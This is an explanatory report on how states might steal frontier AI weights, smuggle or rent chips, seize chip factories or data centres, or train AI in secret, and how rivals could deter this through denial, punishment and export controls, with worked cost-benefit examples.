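# Deterring rival states from seizing or secretly building frontier AI

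## What states might seize or build in secret, and what deterring them means

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models, and governments increasingly treat them as a source of economic and military strength. A government that fears falling behind can try to catch up openly by spending more and building faster. It can also seize the capability from a rival or train a powerful system in secret. Deterrence here means discouraging seizure and secret training. It can involve defences that make such attempts fail, threats of punishment or sabotage, inspections that would expose the attempts, and promises that make it safe to hold back.

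The main rivals are the United States and China, and either may need deterring. Russia also matters. So do the countries that host data centres, because they physically control machines that foreign companies own.

### The parts of frontier AI capability

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, comes from specialised chips that very few factories can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces over 90% of the most advanced chips for AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). Its share of the whole contract chip-making market, including ordinary chips, is lower but still rising. Focus Taiwan reported a share of 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026.

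Chips already in use are only slightly more widely spread than the factories. The research group Epoch AI counts them in "H100-equivalents", multiples of one widely used Nvidia processor, and estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which train some of the best-known models, together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. A thief who breaks into one of those three may steal its models, but most of the world's AI chips are held elsewhere.

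A training run needs a great many chips at once, and after training, the number of chips limits how many copies of the model can run at the same time. This is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a state's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. Data centres house the chips and supply them with electricity and cooling.

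Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it can do. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model. Developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but copying the weights costs almost nothing. A thief also escapes the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push the developer towards caution. According to the same report, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights was known as of December 2025.

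Research methods are harder to define. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, use the term "algorithmic insights" for training techniques, design innovations and test results, and think these may have strategic value beyond that of the weights. Newer models soon overtake the one a set of weights belongs to, while a good method helps with every model that follows. Skilled people know these methods, including some that nobody has written down, and a state can recruit or bribe these people or threaten their families.

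Theft of the physical parts is easier to detect than theft of the copyable parts. An owner will notice that a chip is missing, but a state can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Even an owner who discovers the theft cannot be sure of recovering every copy.

### Seizure and covert training

Seizure means taking AI capability that someone else holds, by force, legal order, theft or diversion. An army might occupy a chip factory, a host government might order the operator of a foreign-owned data centre to hand over control, or hackers might copy a model's weights for their intelligence service. In diversion, goods sold for one destination are quietly sent to another. Diversion is the best quantified of these methods. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents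 into China through 2025. Her median figure of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

Destroying a rival's data centres can set the rival back, but unlike seizure, it gives the attacker no chips or models. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as a direct attack on another country's AI capability.

Ordinary espionage is a borderline case. Copying a rival's finished model weights gives a spy the capability itself, while learning the size of its next training run gives only information about that capability. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their example of an escalation ladder for conflict over AI, which puts spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings on the lowest rung and the theft of weights one rung up, beside covert sabotage. The distinction is less clear for research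 methods, since a stolen training recipe is both information and capability. Open competition, by contrast, includes buying chips legally, hiring willing scientists, and using publicly released models.

Covert training is a training run, or a programme of automated AI research, whose existence, size or purpose a state hides from its rivals or from the inspectors of an agreement. In automated AI research, AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. Keeping only the methods secret does not make training covert, since every AI company does that. Unless the state has signed an agreement that forbids the run, it may be breaking no rule, so a rival that objects has a weaker case than the victim of a theft.

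A state can also combine the two acts, using stolen weights to give a secret project a head start and diverted chips to supply it with machines that appear in nobody's records.

### Why a state would take the risk

The motive that gets the most attention is hope of a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of dominance. At the lesser degree, a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's critical infrastructure all at once. At the greater degree, which they call a strategic monopoly, it could also defeat an adversary's nuclear deterrent, perhaps by finding its submarines and mobile launchers or shooting down its missiles. They most fear a state gaining dominance through automated AI research, because this might turn a modest lead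 into an overwhelming one before anyone else could react.

It is far from clear that AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Under the strict definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a state has such an advantage if it can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. It would have to reduce the expected harm from an enemy's retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires many difficult technical achievements to work together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports further doubts. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent, and other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead.

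These doubts are only partly reassuring, because governments act on what they believe. A state that is wrong about what AI can do may still steal it or build it in secret.

Fear of a rival's advantage can lead a state to steal or secretly build frontier AI even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the worst case, in which a country with a decisive advantage uses it to threaten another's survival. They also show how readily outsiders can infer government involvement in a private company's work. After Google-owned DeepMind built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, fear is a likelier motive than ambition for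 a Chinese theft or hidden project. The same fear might lead a state to launch a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, but theft and concealment take fewer resources and a state can try them without starting a war.

A more everyday version of this fear is dependence. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an export control directive to an AI company, ostensibly over the cybersecurity risks of making its system generally available. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) concludes from this that if defending national infrastructure comes to require frontier AI, every country without its own frontier developer will be seriously exposed if it relies on models that a foreign government can cut off. A middle-sized state could want its own copy of the weights for that reason alone.

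The remaining motive is fear that a rival will lose control of its system, with consequences for everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable one. Their reply to critics in AI Frontiers adds that if a state let AI design its successors with minimal oversight, even its allies would have reason to be alarmed, since the loss of control would threaten them too.

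*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a shared danger of this kind may not slow states down. In its model, two states race to deploy a system that could bring a huge prize to the winner or a catastrophe to both. If the catastrophe would inflict a loss of D on each state, and π is the chance that the system is safe, the state that deploys first faces an expected loss of (1 − π)D. The state that waits faces the same expected loss, because the catastrophe would reach it too. These terms cancel when a state compares going first with going second, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision.

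The result gets worse if each side trusts its own safety work more than the other's. Going first then has an extra benefit of D × (π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. In an invented example where D is 1,000 and a government puts its own chance of a safe system at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8, the premium is 100. The premium grows with D, so the governments most afraid of a catastrophe may be the most eager to go first.

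This conclusion depends on the assumption that the race is already on and the rival will deploy regardless. Tan contrasts his model with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who looked at the stage before a race begins, when both sides can still choose whether to race. Mutual restraint is stable at that stage if the harm from a system that escapes control exceeds the advantage of being first. Both results can hold, and together they favour early agreements over late ones.

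A state that expects a rival to field such a system soon has broadly three options: acquiescence, agreement or coercion. Acquiescence avoids a conflict but leaves the rival to decide how safe the system is and what to use it for. The United States acquiesced when it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb. Agreement means settling in advance how each side may develop the technology and to what ends, and it works only if each can check that the other complies. Coercion runs from sanctions through sabotage to military force, all of which Iran's nuclear programme has faced, and every step risks escalation. Stealing a rival's model is a covert form of coercion. A state can also cheat on the other two options by signing an agreement, or appearing to accept its rival's lead, while it trains its own model in secret.

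### Deterrence, compellence, denial and punishment

The terms deterrence and compellence are older than AI. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, defines them in a chapter of *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, edited by Osinga and Sweijs (2021). Deterrence is discouraging someone, usually a state, from taking an unwanted action, and compellence is the effort to force someone to do something. Persuading a government not to steal a set of model weights is deterrence, while making it delete the weights afterwards, or shut down a training run that has already begun, is compellence. Compellence looks close to hopeless once a file has been copied, since nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, so the main task is to prevent the theft.

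Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. Encrypted weights, vetted staff and guarded buildings serve denial, while the threat of sanctions on the thief's economy serves punishment. According to Mazarr, most classic studies find denial more reliable. An attacker can see a strong defence, but has to guess whether the defender will carry out a punishment that may hurt both sides. Sabotage can be either, depending on its target. Disabling a secret project is denial, because the project fails, while attacking the offender's ports or power grid in response is punishment.

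Mazarr also separates direct deterrence, which protects a state's own territory, from extended deterrence, which protects another state's. Extended deterrence is harder because an attacker may doubt that a distant power will fight for a third party. This matters for AI because the leading chip factories are in Taiwan. An American promise to protect them is extended deterrence, as is any promise to protect data centres in a partner country. Protecting weights stored on servers in California falls under direct deterrence.

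A state that feels cornered may mistake a deterrent threat for preparation for an attack and act sooner. Mazarr therefore recommends combining threats with assurance, a credible promise that a state will not suffer for holding back.

### Seven conditions for success

Mazarr says deterrence depends on three things: how strongly the potential aggressor wants to act, how clear the defender is about what it forbids and how it will respond, and whether the aggressor believes the defender is able and willing to do so. *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, draws on Mazarr's work for a longer checklist. The checklist relies on the idea of a red line, the act or threshold that triggers a response.

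1. The target cannot carry out the unwanted act without crossing the red line. A limit on the size of training runs fails this test if several smaller runs would produce the same capability.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line. A violation that nobody detects costs the violator nothing.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly. Mazarr blames American vagueness, in part, for the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990, where determined attackers talked themselves into expecting no decisive response.
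4. The deterrer's capability is credible: the target believes that it has the technical means to carry out the threat.
5. The deterrer's will is credible: the target believes that it would act despite the costs to itself.
6. The threat is potent enough to outweigh what the target expects to gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits. Perfect rationality is unnecessary, but the consequences have to enter into the decision.

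Abecassis illustrates the terms with Taiwan. China is the target, the United States is the deterrer, and the unwanted act is a large-scale attack on the island. Washington implies that the start of such an attack is its red line but doesn't specify how it would respond. The threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic harm. Some conditions are easy to meet in this case, because China couldn't invade without crossing the line and the whole world would see it.

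The theft of model weights is harder to deter because hackers can steal them undetected. Gekker and colleagues point out that the US government has never said how it would respond to such a theft or to sabotage of American AI infrastructure, and that private companies hold these assets without a clear promise of protection from any government. A foreign intelligence service could reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable. Their study, which involved more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, lists a national AI deterrence strategy among its ten most important priorities. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act well enough to justify a response, is also difficult. American agencies usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack, but they have more trouble producing proof that convinces the public.

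Mazarr reads the historical record as showing that motivation matters more than the other conditions, and that aggressors act from desperation about as often as from opportunism. Japan attacked a stronger opponent in 1941 because its leaders expected every alternative to end in ruin. A state whose leaders think this way may be almost impossible to deter, however visible the red line.

### When the act pays

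The reasoning fits into a short inequality. Wikipedia's article *Deterrence theory* gives the textbook form, in which deterrence holds when the cost of the threatened response, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the benefit of the act multiplied by its chance of success. For seizure and covert training it helps to split those probabilities up. The act pays if

(1 − d) × G > p × r × C

where d is the chance that defences stop the act, G the gain if it succeeds, p the chance that the victim detects it and attributes it correctly, r the chance that the victim then responds, and C the cost of that response to the offender. The left side is the business of denial, and the right side that of punishment. All the numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the parts interact.

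| Case | d | p | r | Expected gain, with G = 100 | Expected cost, with C = 200 | Does the act pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| Stronger defences | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 | No |
| Better detection and attribution | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 80 | 90 | No |
| Some of each | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 60 | 65 | No |

At the starting point, the threatened penalty is twice the prize, but the offender still expects to gain because the chance of suffering the penalty is only one in four. If only one factor changed, deterrence would require a penalty above 320, defences that stop more than half of all attempts, or detection and attribution that succeed more than 80% of the time. The last row shows an easier way, in which moderate improvements on both sides achieve the same result as a large improvement on one.

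Deterrence depends on the offender's own estimates, so a defence that nobody outside knows about may stop a theft but cannot discourage one. Publicity also carries risks. Gekker and colleagues warn that publicly naming AI assets as strategic targets could signal both how valuable and how vulnerable they are.

Fear raises G, which measures the gain from success relative to holding back. Suppose a state expects to lose 60 by holding back, because its rival will pull ahead and exploit the lead. Success now brings 100 and also avoids that loss, so G is 160. Even with the stronger defences in the table, the expected gain is 64 against a cost of 50, so the act is worthwhile again. Measures that would deter an opportunist do not deter a frightened state unless someone also reduces the loss it expects from holding back.

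Punishment must also depend on behaviour, a point Mazarr takes from Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory. Suppose the state sees a 20% chance of suffering the same 200-point response even if it behaves, perhaps because foreign analysts might mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project. It then expects to lose 40 points if it behaves and 50 if it cheats. The threatened response is as severe as before, but only the 10-point difference now discourages cheating.

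The inequality is least reliable when success would bring a decisive advantage, because it treats r as fixed, yet a state that could no longer resist its rival could hardly punish it. Suppose r stays at 0.5 for a failed attempt but falls to 0.05 after a successful one. The expected penalty for success then falls from 50 to 5, and defences would have to stop about 66% of attempts, rather than 50%, to make the act unprofitable. Tan makes a similar point by comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that survives a first strike can still retaliate, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan sees no equivalent second strike against a state that has already deployed a system giving it complete dominance. Patell and Guest's doubts about decisive advantage apply here too, since r need not fall close to zero if AI cannot cancel a nuclear deterrent.

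An early response avoids the problem and also lowers the project's chance of success. If, at the starting values, any response comes in time and always halts the project, the chance of success drops from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. That leaves an expected gain of 60 against a cost of 50. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 then reverses the result, because the expected gain falls to 56 and the cost rises to 60. If the response came only afterwards, p would have to pass 0.8. This is the logic behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states stand ready to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance before it nears completion.

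Timing matters less for most thefts. A stolen model gives the thief, at best, what the owner already has, and the owner can still retaliate a month or a year later. A hidden programme of automated research might leave no chance to retaliate later. Any threatened response has to take effect within the breakout time, the interval between the first detectable sign of a violation and the capability being ready for use.

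## Physical capability: chip factories, chips and data centres

Chip factories, chips and data centres are easier to protect with threats than software is, for five reasons. They have a physical location, outsiders can count them, and only one holder can use them at a time. Their owner or an enemy can destroy or disable them. They also depend on parts, software and upkeep from other companies, often in other countries.

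The first two properties help a victim notice a seizure and work out who is responsible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which helped the states that secured it limit the spread of nuclear weapons. This advantage applies only to the hardware, because AI in general is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

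Only one holder can use a chip at a time, so the owner of seized chips can demand them back and check that they arrived.

An invader gains little from seizing a factory if the owner wrecks the machines first or the supplier stops sending spare parts. Both reduce G, the gain from seizure in the earlier inequality. But they discourage only a state that wants to use the factory, because a state that just wants its rival to lose it would achieve that even if the factory were destroyed.

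### Taiwan's chip factories

The belief that chip factories protect Taiwan is more than two decades old. The original version, the "silicon shield", held that Taiwan's chips, like Kuwait's oil, were so important that the United States would fight to protect them. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) instead proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own factories if China invades. The title comes from a Chinese proverb meaning that no egg can stay whole under a broken nest. The paper's argument has six premises.

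1. Military defence no longer deters reliably. McKinney and Harris think Chinese forces could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China's military aims to succeed within 14 hours and expects the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond.
2. China needs the factories. TSMC was its most important chip supplier, and Chinese plants made only 6% of the chips the country used in 2020.
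3. Losing them would damage other things that Chinese leaders value. High-tech industry would stall in the middle of a war, and the economic harm would last for years. The Communist Party's legitimacy depends on growth and order at home.
4. Chinese leaders weigh these interests against unification. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would not take Taiwan if the Americans handed it over, because it was "not wantable".
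5. Chinese leaders believe that Taiwan would carry out the threat. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that a confirmed invasion would trigger, a public commitment in advance, and plans to evacuate the engineers.
6. Holding back remains bearable for China. Washington would restate that it has no plans to support Taiwanese statehood, so that not invading would not mean losing the island for good.

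Sweden set the precedent in the Second World War, when it threatened to wreck its own iron-ore mines to discourage a German attack. Besides the chip measure, McKinney and Harris propose sanctions, guerrilla resistance and a warning that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. They accept that no single measure would be enough.

They classify the plan as deterrence by punishment, but it is partly denial, because disabling the factories would keep them from any invader who wants to run them. It would also punish China by cutting off chips it buys in peacetime, but only to the extent that China still depends on them.

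The fifth premise is the hardest to believe, because a government under attack would have to wreck its country's most valuable industry. Disabling the most advanced chip-making machines would be less drastic, and *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (Bloomberg Law, May 2024) reports that both TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML have ways to do it. These extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the smallest transistors. Each is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million, and only ASML makes them.

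The full story, which TechCentral republished, describes the shutoff as part of the remote servicing the machines need anyway. ASML told officials about the shutoff when the Dutch government raised the danger of an invasion. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable".

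McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, argues that a remote shutoff could stop all the machines almost at once, with less risk of an accident, and that the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. But before an invasion, China could block the shutoff signal by cutting the fifteen fibre-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet and jamming other communications. McKinney judged Taiwan's satellite backup inadequate because its satellites do not relay data to one another, which makes the system easier to jam. Machines that stopped unless they regularly received permission to continue would not depend on a shutoff signal, but a broken cable could then halt production in peacetime.

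Taiwan may not need to disable its chip factories to deter an invasion. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the production network behind TSMC is the deterrent, because an invader could not run the factories without foreign suppliers. The factories use lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan, speciality chemicals from Japan, and design software from the United States, South Korea and Europe. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they say, its factories would be a reason to invade. They contrast the factories with the oil fields that Japan captured in Indonesia in the Second World War, which a conqueror could operate without such suppliers.

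McKinney thinks this is too comforting. Chinese engineers have already done more with an older generation of lithography machines than many experts expected, and with enough time they might get captured EUV machines working too. Telling Beijing that the factories will fail by themselves could then encourage it to seize them. Sources in the Bloomberg story said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, which supports Pham and Scholten in the short run. But it is uncertain how long captured machines would stay idle, and an invader that plans to hold Taiwan permanently could accept a long delay.

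### Would the threat deter an invasion?

Critics argue that the fate of Taiwan's chip factories would not affect a decision to invade, because China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there. McKinney replies that China has held back for 75 years because an invasion would do it more harm than good, and the factories are now part of that calculation. He cites Chen Wenling, a well-known Chinese economist, who called in 2022 for seizing TSMC to secure China's industry. This shows that some influential people in China think this way, but not that its leaders do.

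Whether the threat to disable Taiwan's chip factories would deter an invasion depends on how strong China's political motive is relative to its expected losses from war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China values unification at 80 and working factories at another 20, and expects losses of 90 from a war. It would then gain by invading if the factories survived and lose if they were disabled. If it expected losses of only 60, it would gain either way. The threat can change China's decision only when the decision is close, so Taiwan still needs its other defences.

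Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles, and that wrecking the industry could harm Taiwan more than China. It favours a chip embargo, which would deny China the same products and leave the factories standing. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, put the damage to the world economy at $2 trillion in the first year. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that US output would fall by 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving, according to Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*.

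McKinney answers that an invasion would cause most of this damage anyway, and that Flournoy's position implies buying chips from an occupied Taiwan after the war. An embargo also leaves the machines in the invader's hands. But the threat is still weakened because Beijing can see how much Taiwan and its friends would lose by carrying it out. Senior Taiwanese officials have publicly rejected blowing up TSMC, though McKinney blames a Chinese disinformation campaign for presenting the idea as an American plot. Taiwan would find it easier to order a remote shutdown if engineers could reverse it, but China might then hope to reverse it too.

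A state that trails in AI might welcome the loss of Taiwan's chip factories. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, point out that America's lead depends heavily on chips from Taiwan, while US export controls have cut China off from the best of them. If the factories stopped, the United States would lose more AI capability than China would. A Chinese government that believed its rival was close to an unbeatable advantage could see an invasion as a way to both achieve unification and slow American AI. Threatening to disable the factories would not deter that government, because it would want them disabled.

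Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict such an invasion. They expect politics to remain the main consideration, and they mention China's weak economy, doubts about its army's readiness and signs that Beijing may not share Silicon Valley's expectations for AI. Their argument still exposes a conflict between the American policies of restricting China's chip supply and deterring an invasion of Taiwan. As McKinney notes, every peacetime restriction reduces the shock China would suffer from losing Taiwan's chips in a war.

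Building chip factories outside Taiwan would leave China less to gain by cutting the island off. The projects Jacobs describes should raise US chip-making capacity by about half by 2030, but the US would still produce only about 10% of the world's output. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that many chips made in Arizona still have to return to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns bare chips into usable components. They see a period before production moves when China could do the most damage to American AI. Moving production successfully would end that period, but it might also give Washington less reason to fight for Taiwan.

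### Data centres on foreign soil

A company that builds a data centre abroad puts its chips where another country's police and army could seize them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the most important example. An Emirati firm, G42, is leading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus there. The first phase of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle and other foreign partners. The owners could not physically stop the government from taking over the site.

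The UAE's dependence on American suppliers restrains it. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that almost all of the country's advanced AI hardware comes from Nvidia, and that much of the software also comes from American companies. A US rule issued in July 2026 let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence, but only until 6 April 2027. In November the United States introduced a general licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions only among preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Washington can therefore stop future deliveries. The UAE also has money at stake in America, where its state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is building data centres.

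After a takeover, losing these ties would hurt the host country gradually. Chips already in the building could keep running, but the host would lose access to replacements, newer models and technical support. That would be a serious loss for a country that wants a lasting AI industry. The threat of it would be a weaker deterrent to a government that needs a large amount of compute only once, for example to train a single model that it expects to change its strategic position.

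The Dutch intervention at Nexperia is a useful comparison, although the company makes simple chips for cars and electronics and has no part in frontier AI. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked a Cold War law, the Goods Availability Act, which let him block or reverse company decisions. He said he feared important technology and production would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

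China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and on 19 November the minister suspended his order. The host government had gained legal control of a foreign-owned company within days but could not control the company's supply chain abroad. The retaliation worked quickly because car factories needed new parts every week, whereas an AI data centre can run for much longer without a delivery.

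A third state may attack a data centre that it could not hold. On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the Gulf. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed direct drone strikes on two data centres in the UAE and damage to another in Bahrain from a nearby strike. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, counts this as the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

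Amazon had designed its UAE network to survive the loss of one zone, a group of data centres with its own power and cooling. The strikes disabled two of its three zones. A second site in Bahrain was damaged in April, and by September Amazon still could not restore its services there or in parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that customers in both countries permanently lost data. Iran said in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes this only to Iranian forces and state-linked media.

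The strikes are evidence of how vulnerable data centres are, but not of a campaign against frontier AI, because these were general cloud facilities. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted US military work; Amazon declined to comment. American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing Iran, so threats of retaliation were less likely to deter it. The buildings' link to the United States might have protected them in peacetime, but here it gave Iran a reason to attack them.

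Iran now uses the same vulnerability to threaten the host countries. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed location of Stargate UAE. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the project confirmed the location, near an air base that hosts US troops. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give land, energy or money to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. This is deterrence by punishment, meant to stop those countries from hosting foreign data centres.

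So far the threats have changed the design of data centres more than the investment in them. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs. An analyst told Liu and Eadicicco (2026), in *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions*, that data-centre security had concentrated on hackers, with guards and fences to keep out intruders. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now want to spread most of the campus across the country, add drone and missile interceptors, and put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 says that work is progressing as planned.

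Spreading the chips across several sites is a form of deterrence by denial, because no single strike would destroy most of them. It does not stop the host country from seizing them, since every site would still be in the UAE.

### Smuggled chips and rented compute

Chips are much easier to move than factories, so a state can obtain them without taking any territory. Export controls are meant to prevent this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which advanced chips need a licence and who may receive them. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries, wherever the chips were going.

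Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, which suggests that smugglers often get around export controls. But those who wilfully violate US export-control law face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

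But these punishments fall on traders rather than on the government that benefits from the chips. If a court jails one middleman, another may take over for a higher fee. The state pays more and loses some shipments, which is a mild form of denial but hardly a deterrent threat.

Enforcement also depends on political will. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that several agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a company they suspect of smuggling American technology to China. A senator demanded to know why the Department of Commerce had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). The suspicions are unproven, but a smuggler who sees agencies disagree for months will lower their estimate of r, the chance that detection leads to a response.

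Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips in a third country instead of smuggling them. BIS had advised that export controls didn't cover sales of computing capacity because the provider shipped nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

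| What happens to the advanced chips | US rule since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| They go to a company with its headquarters in China or another restricted country | Licence needed, as before |
| They go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for US-headquartered recipients that file monthly reports |
| They go to the UAE | Licence needed, except where only preapproved entities take part |
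| A data centre anywhere uses them to provide more than the threshold to a company from a restricted country | Licence needed, with an exemption for commercial recommendation systems |

The rental rule also covers chips already in place. A foreign data centre needs a licence to start using them to serve a restricted customer above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain one. Suppliers must check who owns a data centre's customers. If the operator refuses to disclose this, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

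A company could try to get around the rule by renting 700 chips at each of several sites. If the sites share the work, the rule adds their capacity together, but enforcing it requires someone to discover the link. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make it easier for scattered groups of chips to work together.

A supplier can cut off a customer's access to rented chips at any time, which it cannot do with smuggled chips. But by the time it does, the customer may have finished training its model and taken it away.

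The rule could still fail in court or in practice. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Companies could use that history to challenge the rule. Enforcement abroad also requires cooperation from governments that profit from data centres. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS has responded by warning that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, which would put pressure on governments as well as the smugglers it can already prosecute.

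### Do export controls slow a rival?

Chinese companies provide some of the best evidence that chip shortages hurt them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite the head of Huawei's cloud business, who acknowledged in 2024 that China had limited computing power. The chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, called access to advanced chips its biggest challenge, and the company delayed a model for lack of compute. The scale of smuggling is further evidence, since buyers would not pay extra and risk losing shipments if Chinese chips met their needs.

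Opponents of strict controls argue that shortages create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms worked harder on their own AI chips after the first bans in 2022, and that Huawei made significant progress. Nvidia meanwhile lost its entire share of the Chinese market. American officials concluded that selling China somewhat older chips, but not the newest designs, could slow its push for chip independence.

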